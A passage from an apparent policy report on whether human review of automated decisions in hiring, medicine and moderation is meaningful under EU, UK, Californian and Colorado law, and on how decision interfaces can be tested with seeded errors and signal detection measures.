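European data protection regulators have held that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. Under guidelines they finalised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

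The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To assess this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which includes using software to predict a person's performance at work. If the involvement wasn't meaningful and the decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

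The ICO's *Recruitment Rewired*, published in March 2026, looks at how more than 30 employers use automation in hiring. Under the statutory test, a recruiter's reason for clicking matters. If she rejects someone only because the screen shows a low score, the click alone doesn't make her involvement meaningful. Her involvement could be meaningful if she first read the application and reached her own view, so a log that records only clicks can't show whether it was.

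California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the National Law Review explains. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who has that authority but doesn't know what a score of 61 predicts would fail this test.

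Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 defines meaningful human review for people who ask to have an adverse decision reconsidered. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

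These definitions resemble one another, but they have different consequences:

| Law | When its rules on automated decisions apply | What happens if a reviewer is meaningfully involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, which can include a score that others draw strongly on | Article 22 usually doesn't apply |
| UK | There is no meaningful human involvement | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
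| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | The rules don't apply |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision | The rules still apply unless the employer rebuts the presumption |

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different". If the invented company's recruiter reads every application carefully and also sees its score, the company would probably owe applicants nothing under these rules in California. In Colorado, it would have to notify them unless it could show that the scores made no material difference.

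California's approach gives companies a reason to employ competent reviewers by exempting them from other duties if they do. Its weakness is that companies judge their own reviewers and, if satisfied, tell applicants nothing. New York's hiring law has the same weakness. Colorado employers also assess themselves, but they must be ready to defend that assessment with evidence.

When California's rules apply, a company must explain, before using the technology, what it is for, what kinds of personal information it uses and what role people play. Applicants can generally opt out, but the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* says a company need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Another exception covers technology used only to assess whether someone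 can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

### After a rejection in Colorado

Under Senate Bill 26-189, an employer must tell applicants that it uses covered software before the software influences a decision about them. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough. A rejection then starts further deadlines, which Staney takes from the adopted rules:

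| Event | What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects the applicant | Describe the decision and the software's role, and explain his rights | 30 days |
| He asks for more information | Answer the request | 15 days |
| He asks for human review | Confirm the request | 10 days |
| He asks for human review | Complete the review | 45 days |

Colorado's statute requires a description of the software's role and a way to request further details, such as the software's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data it used. The company's vague rejection email would not be enough because it doesn't mention the software. But the statute doesn't require as much detail as the better email, which gave the applicant's score and named the missing customs experience.

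The Attorney General's drafts went further. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required notices to give the principal reasons for the decision. A reference to "internal standards or policies" would have been too vague. If a score was one of those reasons, the notice had to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. The October draft kept these elements and added a requirement to tell applicants about any factor that automatically disqualified them and any information that was missing.

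Under Colorado law, the logistics applicant may correct personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software misread his employment dates, he could have them corrected. If it read "export documentation clerk" correctly but did not count the job as customs experience, the data may be accurate and only the inference wrong, in which case he would need a human review.

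The employer must offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists relevant factors, including potential harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The invented company, which received 2,000 applications, could hardly argue that spending eight and a half hours on 85 reviews is unreasonable.

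AI may not assist in the review, so the company can't have another model reread the CV and give the recruiter a new recommendation. The statute also requires that she have enough information to understand the original output. The company could meet both requirements by showing her the score and the factors behind it only after she has recorded her own judgement.

The deadlines may be too long for hiring. If the company sent its notice on the thirtieth day, the applicant asked for a review the same day and the company took the full 45 days, he would get an answer 75 days after the rejection, when someone else might already have the job.

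### What a system must show its reviewers

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the reviewer's tools more directly. It classifies software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or triages emergency patients as high-risk. It does not classify ordinary content moderation this way, although the Digital Services Act separately requires notices and a complaint system. Under the AI Act, the company that supplies a system is its "provider", which in hiring is usually the developer.

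Under Article 13, the developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. They must also explain the human oversight measures, including any that help people interpret the output. For the score of 61, a developer could explain that the software predicts which applicants a recruiter would invite, not how well they would do the job, and that it can't reliably distinguish a 61 from a 65.

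However, those instructions go to the company that deploys the system, and a recruiter might never read them. Article 13 does not specifically require a margin of error beside every score. Whether the recruiter learns how uncertain a score is therefore depends partly on how the developer designs the screen and how the employer trains her.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

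- understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

Unusually, the Act names automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. But knowing about this bias may not protect a reviewer from it. In the American hiring experiment, participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor still tended to follow them. A warning beside the score could help a company show that it had told its recruiters about the bias, but might not change their decisions.

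The ability to override also protects people only partly if overriding takes 62 seconds and agreeing takes two. Article 14 doesn't limit the number of clicks or require the two choices to take equal effort. An authority could argue that a burdensome form prevents effective oversight, but it would need evidence that the form discouraged reviewers from correcting errors.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the system operates, tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and inform people when it uses one to make or help make decisions about them. The article doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have, so an employer could give a trained recruiter full authority and still set a target of 60 cases an hour.

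Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, this right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. An applicant could therefore use it even if a recruiter had considered the software's output before rejecting him.

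The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring systems, and the requirements in Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. Some news reports from 2026 still give the original start date of 2 August 2026.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also requires developers to describe their software's intended uses and known limitations to deployers, and to give them instructions for monitoring and meaningful human review. Developers must also report material updates, which can include changes to default settings as well as to the model. These reports could matter whenever a developer retrains its software, because many scores may change without any sign on the recruiter's screen.

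In American medicine, what software shows a clinician helps determine whether it is legally a medical device. Under federal law, software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives recommendations.
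4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition gives developers a strong reason to explain their recommendations, since a product that meets all four avoids device regulation. The FDA warned in 2022 guidance that people are more likely to rely on automated advice when they have little time to check it. It classified software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed another part of its approach, saying it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

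Clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, and reviewing it may not help. In the experiment with chest X-rays, heatmaps did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. Software that analyses X-rays would not qualify for this exemption, but the experiment suggests that, for software that does, a visible explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether clinicians catch errors.

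### Who enforces the rules

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Attorney General can't yet enforce it. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. The Attorney General may not enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that request. The rules become final 20 days after publication, which follows a formal opinion from the Attorney General.

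Even without the lawsuit, employers would face little immediate risk of a penalty. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't use it to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law in the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

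The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the department or define such violations. The Chamber wanted a published estimate of the costs and at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. Its complaint about the timetable is reasonable, because employers may have only weeks between the final rules and 1 January to change notices, train reviewers and redesign their records.

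California divides enforcement between its attorney general and its privacy agency. For 2025 and 2026, companies that break the state's privacy law can be fined up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional. If an agency counted each applicant who should have received a notice as a separate violation, the invented company could be fined up to about $5.3 million for its 2,000 applications, or $16 million if the violations were intentional.

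In Europe, enforcement of the rules on automated decisions already extends beyond credit scoring. Uber received a fine over automated decisions in 2026, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, plans a coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. Authorities that inspect an employer's records will need to distinguish a recruiter who considered an application from one who only clicked. Timestamps could reveal reviews too quick to be real, but a long pause might mean that the recruiter read the CV carefully or that she was away from her desk.

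## How a decision interface can be tested

The seeded-error test is one of five common methods for testing a decision interface. The tester mixes recommendations known to be wrong with correct ones and counts how many of each the reviewer rejects. This can show whether a recruiter catches mistakes when timestamps can't distinguish a careful recruiter from an absent one.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
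|---|---|---|
| Inspection against a checklist | Whether a part exists, such as an override button or an appeal form | Whether it works when people use it |
| Usability test, in which people do typical tasks while a tester watches | Where they get stuck or misread the screen | How often they accept wrong recommendations, unless the tasks include some |
| Seeded-error test | The shares of wrong and right recommendations that reviewers reject | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
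| Randomised comparison of two designs | Whether the design changes decisions | Which decisions are better, unless the tester knows the right answers |
| Analysis of logs (time per case, overrides, outcomes of appeals) | What reviewers do under real workloads | Their reasons, and errors that nobody noticed |

The admissions experiment was a randomised comparison with no right answers to check decisions against, so it could show that the displayed score hardly affected officers' decisions, but not whether those decisions were good. The software fault at the Allegheny hotline amounted to an accidental seeded-error test, because researchers could later work out which scores had been wrong.

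Logs are most useful for showing that real review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on an average claim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, argues similarly that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A plausible override rate proves much less, since the reviewer may be overriding the wrong decisions.

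Usability methods are better at revealing what reviewers need. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, people who had checked an AI's grades then designed better screens on paper. They wanted a clear description of their role, more insight into how the AI graded, and contact with other reviewers. A workshop like this can't show how many wrong grades participants would catch with the new screens.

When a reviewer fails to correct a planted error, the tester has to find out why, because each cause needs a different fix. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Suppose a recruiter accepts a low score for an applicant whose customs experience the software missed. The CV may have been behind a link, she may not know customs work, or she may have noticed the mistake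 and decided the override form was too much trouble.

### What the EDPS checklist can establish

In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, with about 40 items that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. Testers could measure some items but verify others only from documents.

| Checklist item | What would verify it |
|---|---|
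| Error detection rate | A seeded-error test |
| Accuracy and speed of responses to planted anomalies | Results of each exercise |
| Operators' decisions without the system | A test on cases with known answers |
| Override frequency and average reaction time | Logs |
| Agreement between operators | Two people judging the same cases separately |
| Errors in past decisions | A sample of logs, for example 10% |
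| Roles, escalation procedures and permission to override | Written policies and job descriptions |
| Training on the system's limits and on automation bias | Course materials and attendance records |
| Expertise | A competency matrix, which lists the skills each role needs |

For several items, the two kinds of evidence could disagree. An inspector who finds the override button on the screen could confirm that it is "easily accessible", while a tester who times the whole override might find that it takes 62 seconds. A policy can set a maximum workload for each shift, but only the logs show whether managers keep to it. The right to halt the system without reprisal is hardest to verify, because staff may be afraid to use it even when a document grants it.

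The checklist has no pass marks, so an institution could define an error detection rate, report it to management every quarter and tick both boxes while its reviewers caught only 5% of errors. The EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment, not formal compliance checks. It also warns against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, so a large number of caught errors may be evidence of a bad model.

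The checklist builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), which also called for standard metrics of oversight. The briefing recommends regular external audits of how much operators rely on the system, when they see its output, how usable the interface is, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to disagree with it. One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, that figure doesn't measure how carefully the officers checked the recommendations. An audit could have measured this by planting errors and counting how many the officers caught.

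Airports already use a similar test. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed the item. This makes the seeded-error test a permanent part of the job, and the EDPS recommends it to keep operators alert. But it tests whether people can find an object, which may be easier than rejecting an answer that software has already recommended.

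### Two screens with almost the same accuracy

Signal detection theory is a way to interpret the two percentages from a seeded-error test together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the theory's basic version to model people who work with automated aids. Suppose each recommendation looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold of suspicion and rejects every recommendation above it.

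Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of her threshold for rejecting a recommendation from the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means she needs stronger evidence to reject one.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
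| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60% | 30% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| Correct decisions, if 80% of recommendations are right | 84.0% | 84.4% |

To calculate these figures, a tester converts each percentage to a *z* value, its position on a standard bell curve. *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and *F* is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. For screen A, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51. For screen B, the *z* values are −0.52 and −2.05.

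Reviewers can tell correct automated decisions from incorrect ones equally well on both screens, but they are less willing to disagree on screen B. Screen B might differ from screen A only in having a longer override form. The developer should look at what discourages reviewers from disagreeing. If sensitivity had fallen, the developer would need to give reviewers better information.

Anyone who measured only accuracy would slightly prefer screen B, although it lets through 70% of the errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of this problem. It compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that presents evidence about possible answers. The second design left people's criterion close to where it was without AI, but accuracy and agreement rates do not show this difference between the designs.

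In 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, screen A's reviewers would catch 60 more errors than screen B's but also reject 64 more correct recommendations. As with the forcing designs, which screen is better depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models only the effect on accuracy and finds that when people and the AI are about equally accurate, people do best if they lean neither towards accepting its advice nor towards rejecting it. When the AI is more accurate, they do better if they lean towards accepting it.

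The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations. If the spreads differ, *d′* can change merely because reviewers now need more or less suspicion before they reject a recommendation.

### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 errors. When comparing two screens, 100 planted errors on each are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 30%, but a good chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% would require nearly 400 on each.

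It is harder to show that sensitivity has stayed the same. With 100 wrong and 400 right recommendations on each screen, the margin of error would be about ±0.5 for the difference in *d′* and ±0.24 for the difference in *c*. The test would clearly show that people had become less willing to disagree on screen B, but they could still be somewhat better or worse at recognising errors. These margins are calculated as if every judgement were independent, although 100 errors shown to five recruiters provide less information about the rest of the staff than 100 errors spread over fifty recruiters.

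Planting errors at a realistic rate makes a test long. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers must judge 5,000 of them to see 100 errors, which takes about 83 hours at 60 cases an hour. Raising the share to 20% reduces the work to 500 cases and a little over eight hours. But people miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when targets are rare, so reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors in the shorter test than they do at work.

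The tester also needs to know which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is uncertain for fairness in hiring. A developer might define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority applicants, but it is unclear whether the employer's reviewers would have to accept that definition. Without agreement on the right answer, it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

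Testing with factual errors avoids much of this difficulty. A tester can take an application that lists three years of customs work and plant the finding "no customs experience". A test for racial or gender bias needs many trials with equally qualified candidates, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

### How manufacturers test medical devices

American regulation of medical devices offers a working precedent. Regulators treat users' mistakes as foreseeable, which *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics* describes as moving the burden from the user's carefulness to the device's robustness. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines the user interface broadly enough to include displays, controls, alarms, labels and training. Its recommended process ends in a test called human factors validation:

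1. Describe the device's users, its interface and the places where people will use it.
2. Identify the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or not at all.
3. Try out prototypes and fix the problems, preferably by changing the design. Warnings and training are less reliable.
4. Recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The manufacturer's own employees may take part only in rare cases.
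5. Give participants the training that real users would get, then wait for an hour or more, because people forget.
6. Have them carry out every critical task on the final design, in realistic conditions such as dim light or competing alarms. They get no help and don't explain their thinking aloud.
7. Record errors and close calls, then ask participants what happened.
8. Find the cause of each serious problem, change the design and test the change.

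In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants testing an infusion pump start to flush the tubing while it is still connected to the patient. Two others make no mistake but say in the interview that the options on the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

A manufacturer can't settle such a problem by promising more training or clearer instructions unless it has evidence that they work. It also can't put off fixing a harmful flaw until the next version. Some risk may remain if reducing it further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh that risk.

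The minimum of 15 participants comes from a study of 60 software users, in which samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems and never less than 90%. But finding a problem takes fewer people than measuring how often it occurs. If 15 nurses each saw one wrong recommendation and nine rejected it, the true share of nurses who would reject it could be from about 36% to 80%. The FDA calls its test primarily qualitative and sets no acceptable error rate.

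The guidance is not binding, although a federal regulation requires manufacturers of certain devices to validate their designs. The FDA issued a revised version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updates definitions and documentation but leaves the process largely unchanged.

Separate guidance from May 2026 covers which results manufacturers should submit. FDA staff gave examples at a July town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A manufacturer that replaces an implanted pump's monochrome programming screen with a touchscreen needs a new validation study. One that improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions, but keeps the same interface, needs only a conclusion and a short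 summary. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that manufacturers may now also cite an interface's history, simplicity or existing safeguards as reasons not to submit test data, but advises them to be ready to share the results anyway.

The lesion example shows a weakness of this approach for decision software. A new algorithm can change a reviewer's job even if the interface stays the same. If the new algorithm's errors are rarer or look different, the catch rate measured in the old test no longer applies.

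### What is known of the effect

Evidence that these tests make devices safer is thin. *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices* reports 423 American recalls linked to interface errors between 2012 and 2015. Those years precede the 2016 guidance, and without a comparable later count, the figure can't show whether the guidance helped. *Impact of Design on Medical Device Safety*, a review, cites studies in which attention to human factors improved patient safety and helped patients keep to their treatment. These studies support attention to human factors in general more than any particular rule.

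*A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* describes a manufacturer's test in which 17 participants successfully completed 196 of 201 scenarios and made errors only the first time they tried a task. The review team decided that the device needed no changes. The result suggests that people can learn to use the system, but it doesn't show how often they will make mistakes after months at home.

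The published record on medical AI contains little about how clinicians work with the software. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the FDA's public summaries of AI devices and found that they often cited general usability standards, but that fewer described tests of clinicians' interaction with the AI, their trust in it or its place in their workflow. Manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries omit. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) put their count in the title of their paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Medicine therefore has a tried procedure for finding interface flaws, but little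 proof that clinicians catch the AI's errors.

### What hiring, triage and moderation would need

A device test usually checks whether a nurse can read an alarm and respond to it. A test of decision software would have to treat recognising a wrong recommendation as a separate critical task. It would need enough planted errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them, and enough correct recommendations to show whether reviewers had simply become suspicious of everything.

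The test should also run at the speed of real work. The FDA advises manufacturers not to time tasks unless speed matters clinically, but a recruiter with 60 cases an hour is always short of time. She should take the test with her usual targets and override form and a full queue, including in the last hour of a shift. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Testing them in a quiet room with a friendly researcher would remove several of the pressures that stop them from doing so.

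The EDPS recommends planted test cases only when they neither affect individuals nor impair operators' performance. An employer could alter a copy of an old application and make sure the system sends no email about it. A platform could use archived posts that several moderators have already judged. In an emergency department, an invented patient in the live queue would take a nurse's attention from a real one, so simulated shifts are safer. If managers punish people for missed errors, people will learn to look for the test cases, which is one reason to use the results to fix the interface first.

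A test of the recruiter's screen also does not cover applications that never reach it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes the same limit on oversight. To test for this, the tester could submit good applications with unusual job titles at the start of the process and count how many a person reads.

Notices to applicants, patients and users need testing too. The FDA has participants answer open, neutral questions about information they must understand. An employer could show 15 former applicants its rejection email, ask them why the company rejected the recipient and what they would do next, and then watch them try to appeal. If five can't find the appeal form, the employer has enough evidence to move the link without testing a larger sample.

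An interface must be tested again after any redesign, though the FDA lets manufacturers test only the parts the change affects. For decision software, a new cut-off, a retrained model or an extra field in the override form should count as a redesign. The EDPS also wants institutions to re-examine their oversight whenever they update a system. The employer would need new cases for each test, because a recruiter who remembers the missing customs experience from the last one will catch it again however the screen is designed.

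## Whether regulators should assess the interface as well as the model

Testing an interface with real reviewers takes time and skill, and many companies won't do it unless a regulator or a customer asks. Researchers and public bodies disagree about whether regulators should ask. Some want regulators to assess the interface together with the model, while others want them to deal with the model first. A regulator could also judge only the final decisions and leave the design to the company, or require an institution to justify using the system at all.

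### One model, several answers

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers should "regulate the human-in-the-loop system" instead of carelessly adding a person to an automated system. They describe the many roles a person might play, so that regulators can choose among them. A recruiter who must catch errors, for example, needs different tools from one who must explain decisions to applicants.

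Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating the user interfaces of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They point out that laws already require marketing emails to include unsubscribe buttons and interfaces to be usable by people with disabilities. A rule that users must be able to interrupt an agent would also force developers to build agents that can stop. They warn that without such rules, developers may drop useful features for convenience or because of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page on live users.

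In hiring, the same model can give different answers depending on how the company sets it up. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models the same 210 invented CVs and varied the kind of answer they requested. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but it shortlisted both versions every time when asked only whether to shortlist or reject. When the models compared two CVs, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of the models chose it less than half the time if it came first.

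Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut-off score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 61 therefore usually meant "shortlist" from the first model and "reject" from the second. If the logistics company switched models but kept its cut-off of 65, its shortlisting standard would change.

No recruiters took part in this experiment, so it supports testing a model as the customer has configured it, which an auditor could do without looking at the recruiter's screen. The evidence for assessing the screen comes from experiments with people. In the experiment with photographs of meals, for example, delaying or hiding the AI's suggestion made people less likely to follow a wrong one.

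A rule about interfaces could make a harmful feature compulsory. For example, a regulator might reasonably have required an explanation beside every score before experiments found that explanations often make people accept wrong recommendations as well as correct ones. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger and want regulators to test how rules affect users, starting with features that developers have little reason to add voluntarily. Their approach is convincing for appeals, where requiring a text box, as the Commission did with Meta, is unlikely to do harm. For scores and explanations, requiring test results would be safer than requiring a particular design.

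### Fixing the model first

Under the EDPS checklist, which warns against systems that need frequent human intervention, oversight is no substitute for sound system design. An institution should deal with such a system's risks before putting it into use, because an override button does not make an unfit system acceptable. The interface still matters, and the checklist also covers usability tests and override buttons.

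A calculation shows when this order makes sense. Suppose three employers each receive 1,000 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Share reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, good screen | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Slightly better model, poor screen | 150 | 30% | 105 |
| Much better model, no review | 50 | 0% | 50 |

An employer that can buy a much better model should do so before redesigning the interface. If the best available model is only slightly better, improving the interface prevents more errors. Hate speech detection and sepsis alerts are closer to the second case, because even good models produce many false alarms.

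Testing the model alone can also lead regulators to overestimate how well people will do when they use it. The online workers who matched biographies to occupations did worse with a good model's help than the model did by itself.

Interfaces and models both change, so the risk that an assessment will soon go out of date is not a reason to concentrate on the model. Companies can change a screen every week, and retraining a model can move many applicants up or down the scale, as the American university's admissions models showed.

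### Judging only the combined result

A regulator could instead limit errors in the final decisions and let companies choose any design that meets the limit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests the kind of comparison this would need. Researchers would compare people working alone, people given an AI's prediction, people given a prediction and reasons linked to evidence, and a system that defers or asks for missing information. They would measure the quality of the decisions and whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups or jobs. The review does not propose leaving design unregulated, but a regulator with these results would have less need to prescribe a design.

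This approach would let a company use a better design as soon as it had evidence that the design worked. But equally accurate designs can lead to different errors, as with screens A and B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. They worked either alone or with help based on AI output that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was present. The task imitated a criminal investigation, where needing less evidence could mean accusing more innocent people.

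The criterion for reporting a theme was 1.16 without AI, and the designs that included a recommendation lowered it modestly, by 0.19 to 0.34. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, so requiring less evidence was not necessarily a mistake. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not prevent the shift.

A regulator could address this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of error and checking that the limits are met for each group of applicants. It would still have trouble measuring mistaken rejections. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a randomised trial of AI-run interviews that followed applicants through to retention and productivity, but nobody can measure the productivity of someone the employer did not hire.

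Results also can't replace rules about notices and appeals, because people may be entitled to a notice or an appeal even when the decision was right. CK did not have to prove that her credit score was wrong before Dun & Bradstreet Austria owed her an explanation.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for harm from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it.

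One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers.

Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

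Better interfaces would not remove his objections. Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Policies also require both consistency and flexibility without explaining how to balance them. Even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, and an accurate facial recognition system with careful operators would still expand surveillance.

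Green would therefore make a government agency do the following before it uses an algorithm for important decisions:

1. Show that the use is not one that should be banned outright.
2. Show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and transparent, and suits a decision that may require individual judgement.
3. If staff will work with it, test it with members of the public and then with practitioners, to show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve.
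4. Plan how to monitor its use afterwards.
5. Publish the case for using it and obtain approval from the public or an elected body.

His model for the last step is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

The Allegheny hotline is the best counterexample to Green's view of reviewers. Staff there recognised many scores that were too low, and a later study found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities. Rejecting software also leaves decisions to people, who make mistakes and have biases too. Green acknowledges the finding about the hotline staff but gives more weight to studies in which people overrode software badly. His claim is too broad for jobs where staff have information the software lacks. His proposal still works, because an agency with capable reviewers could pass the tests he proposes.

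The proposal is harder to apply outside government. An employer could publish a similar justification, but applicants couldn't vote it down.

### Eight tutors and a redesigned screen

A three-month study of real oversight work shows some of what a better interface can and cannot do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect.

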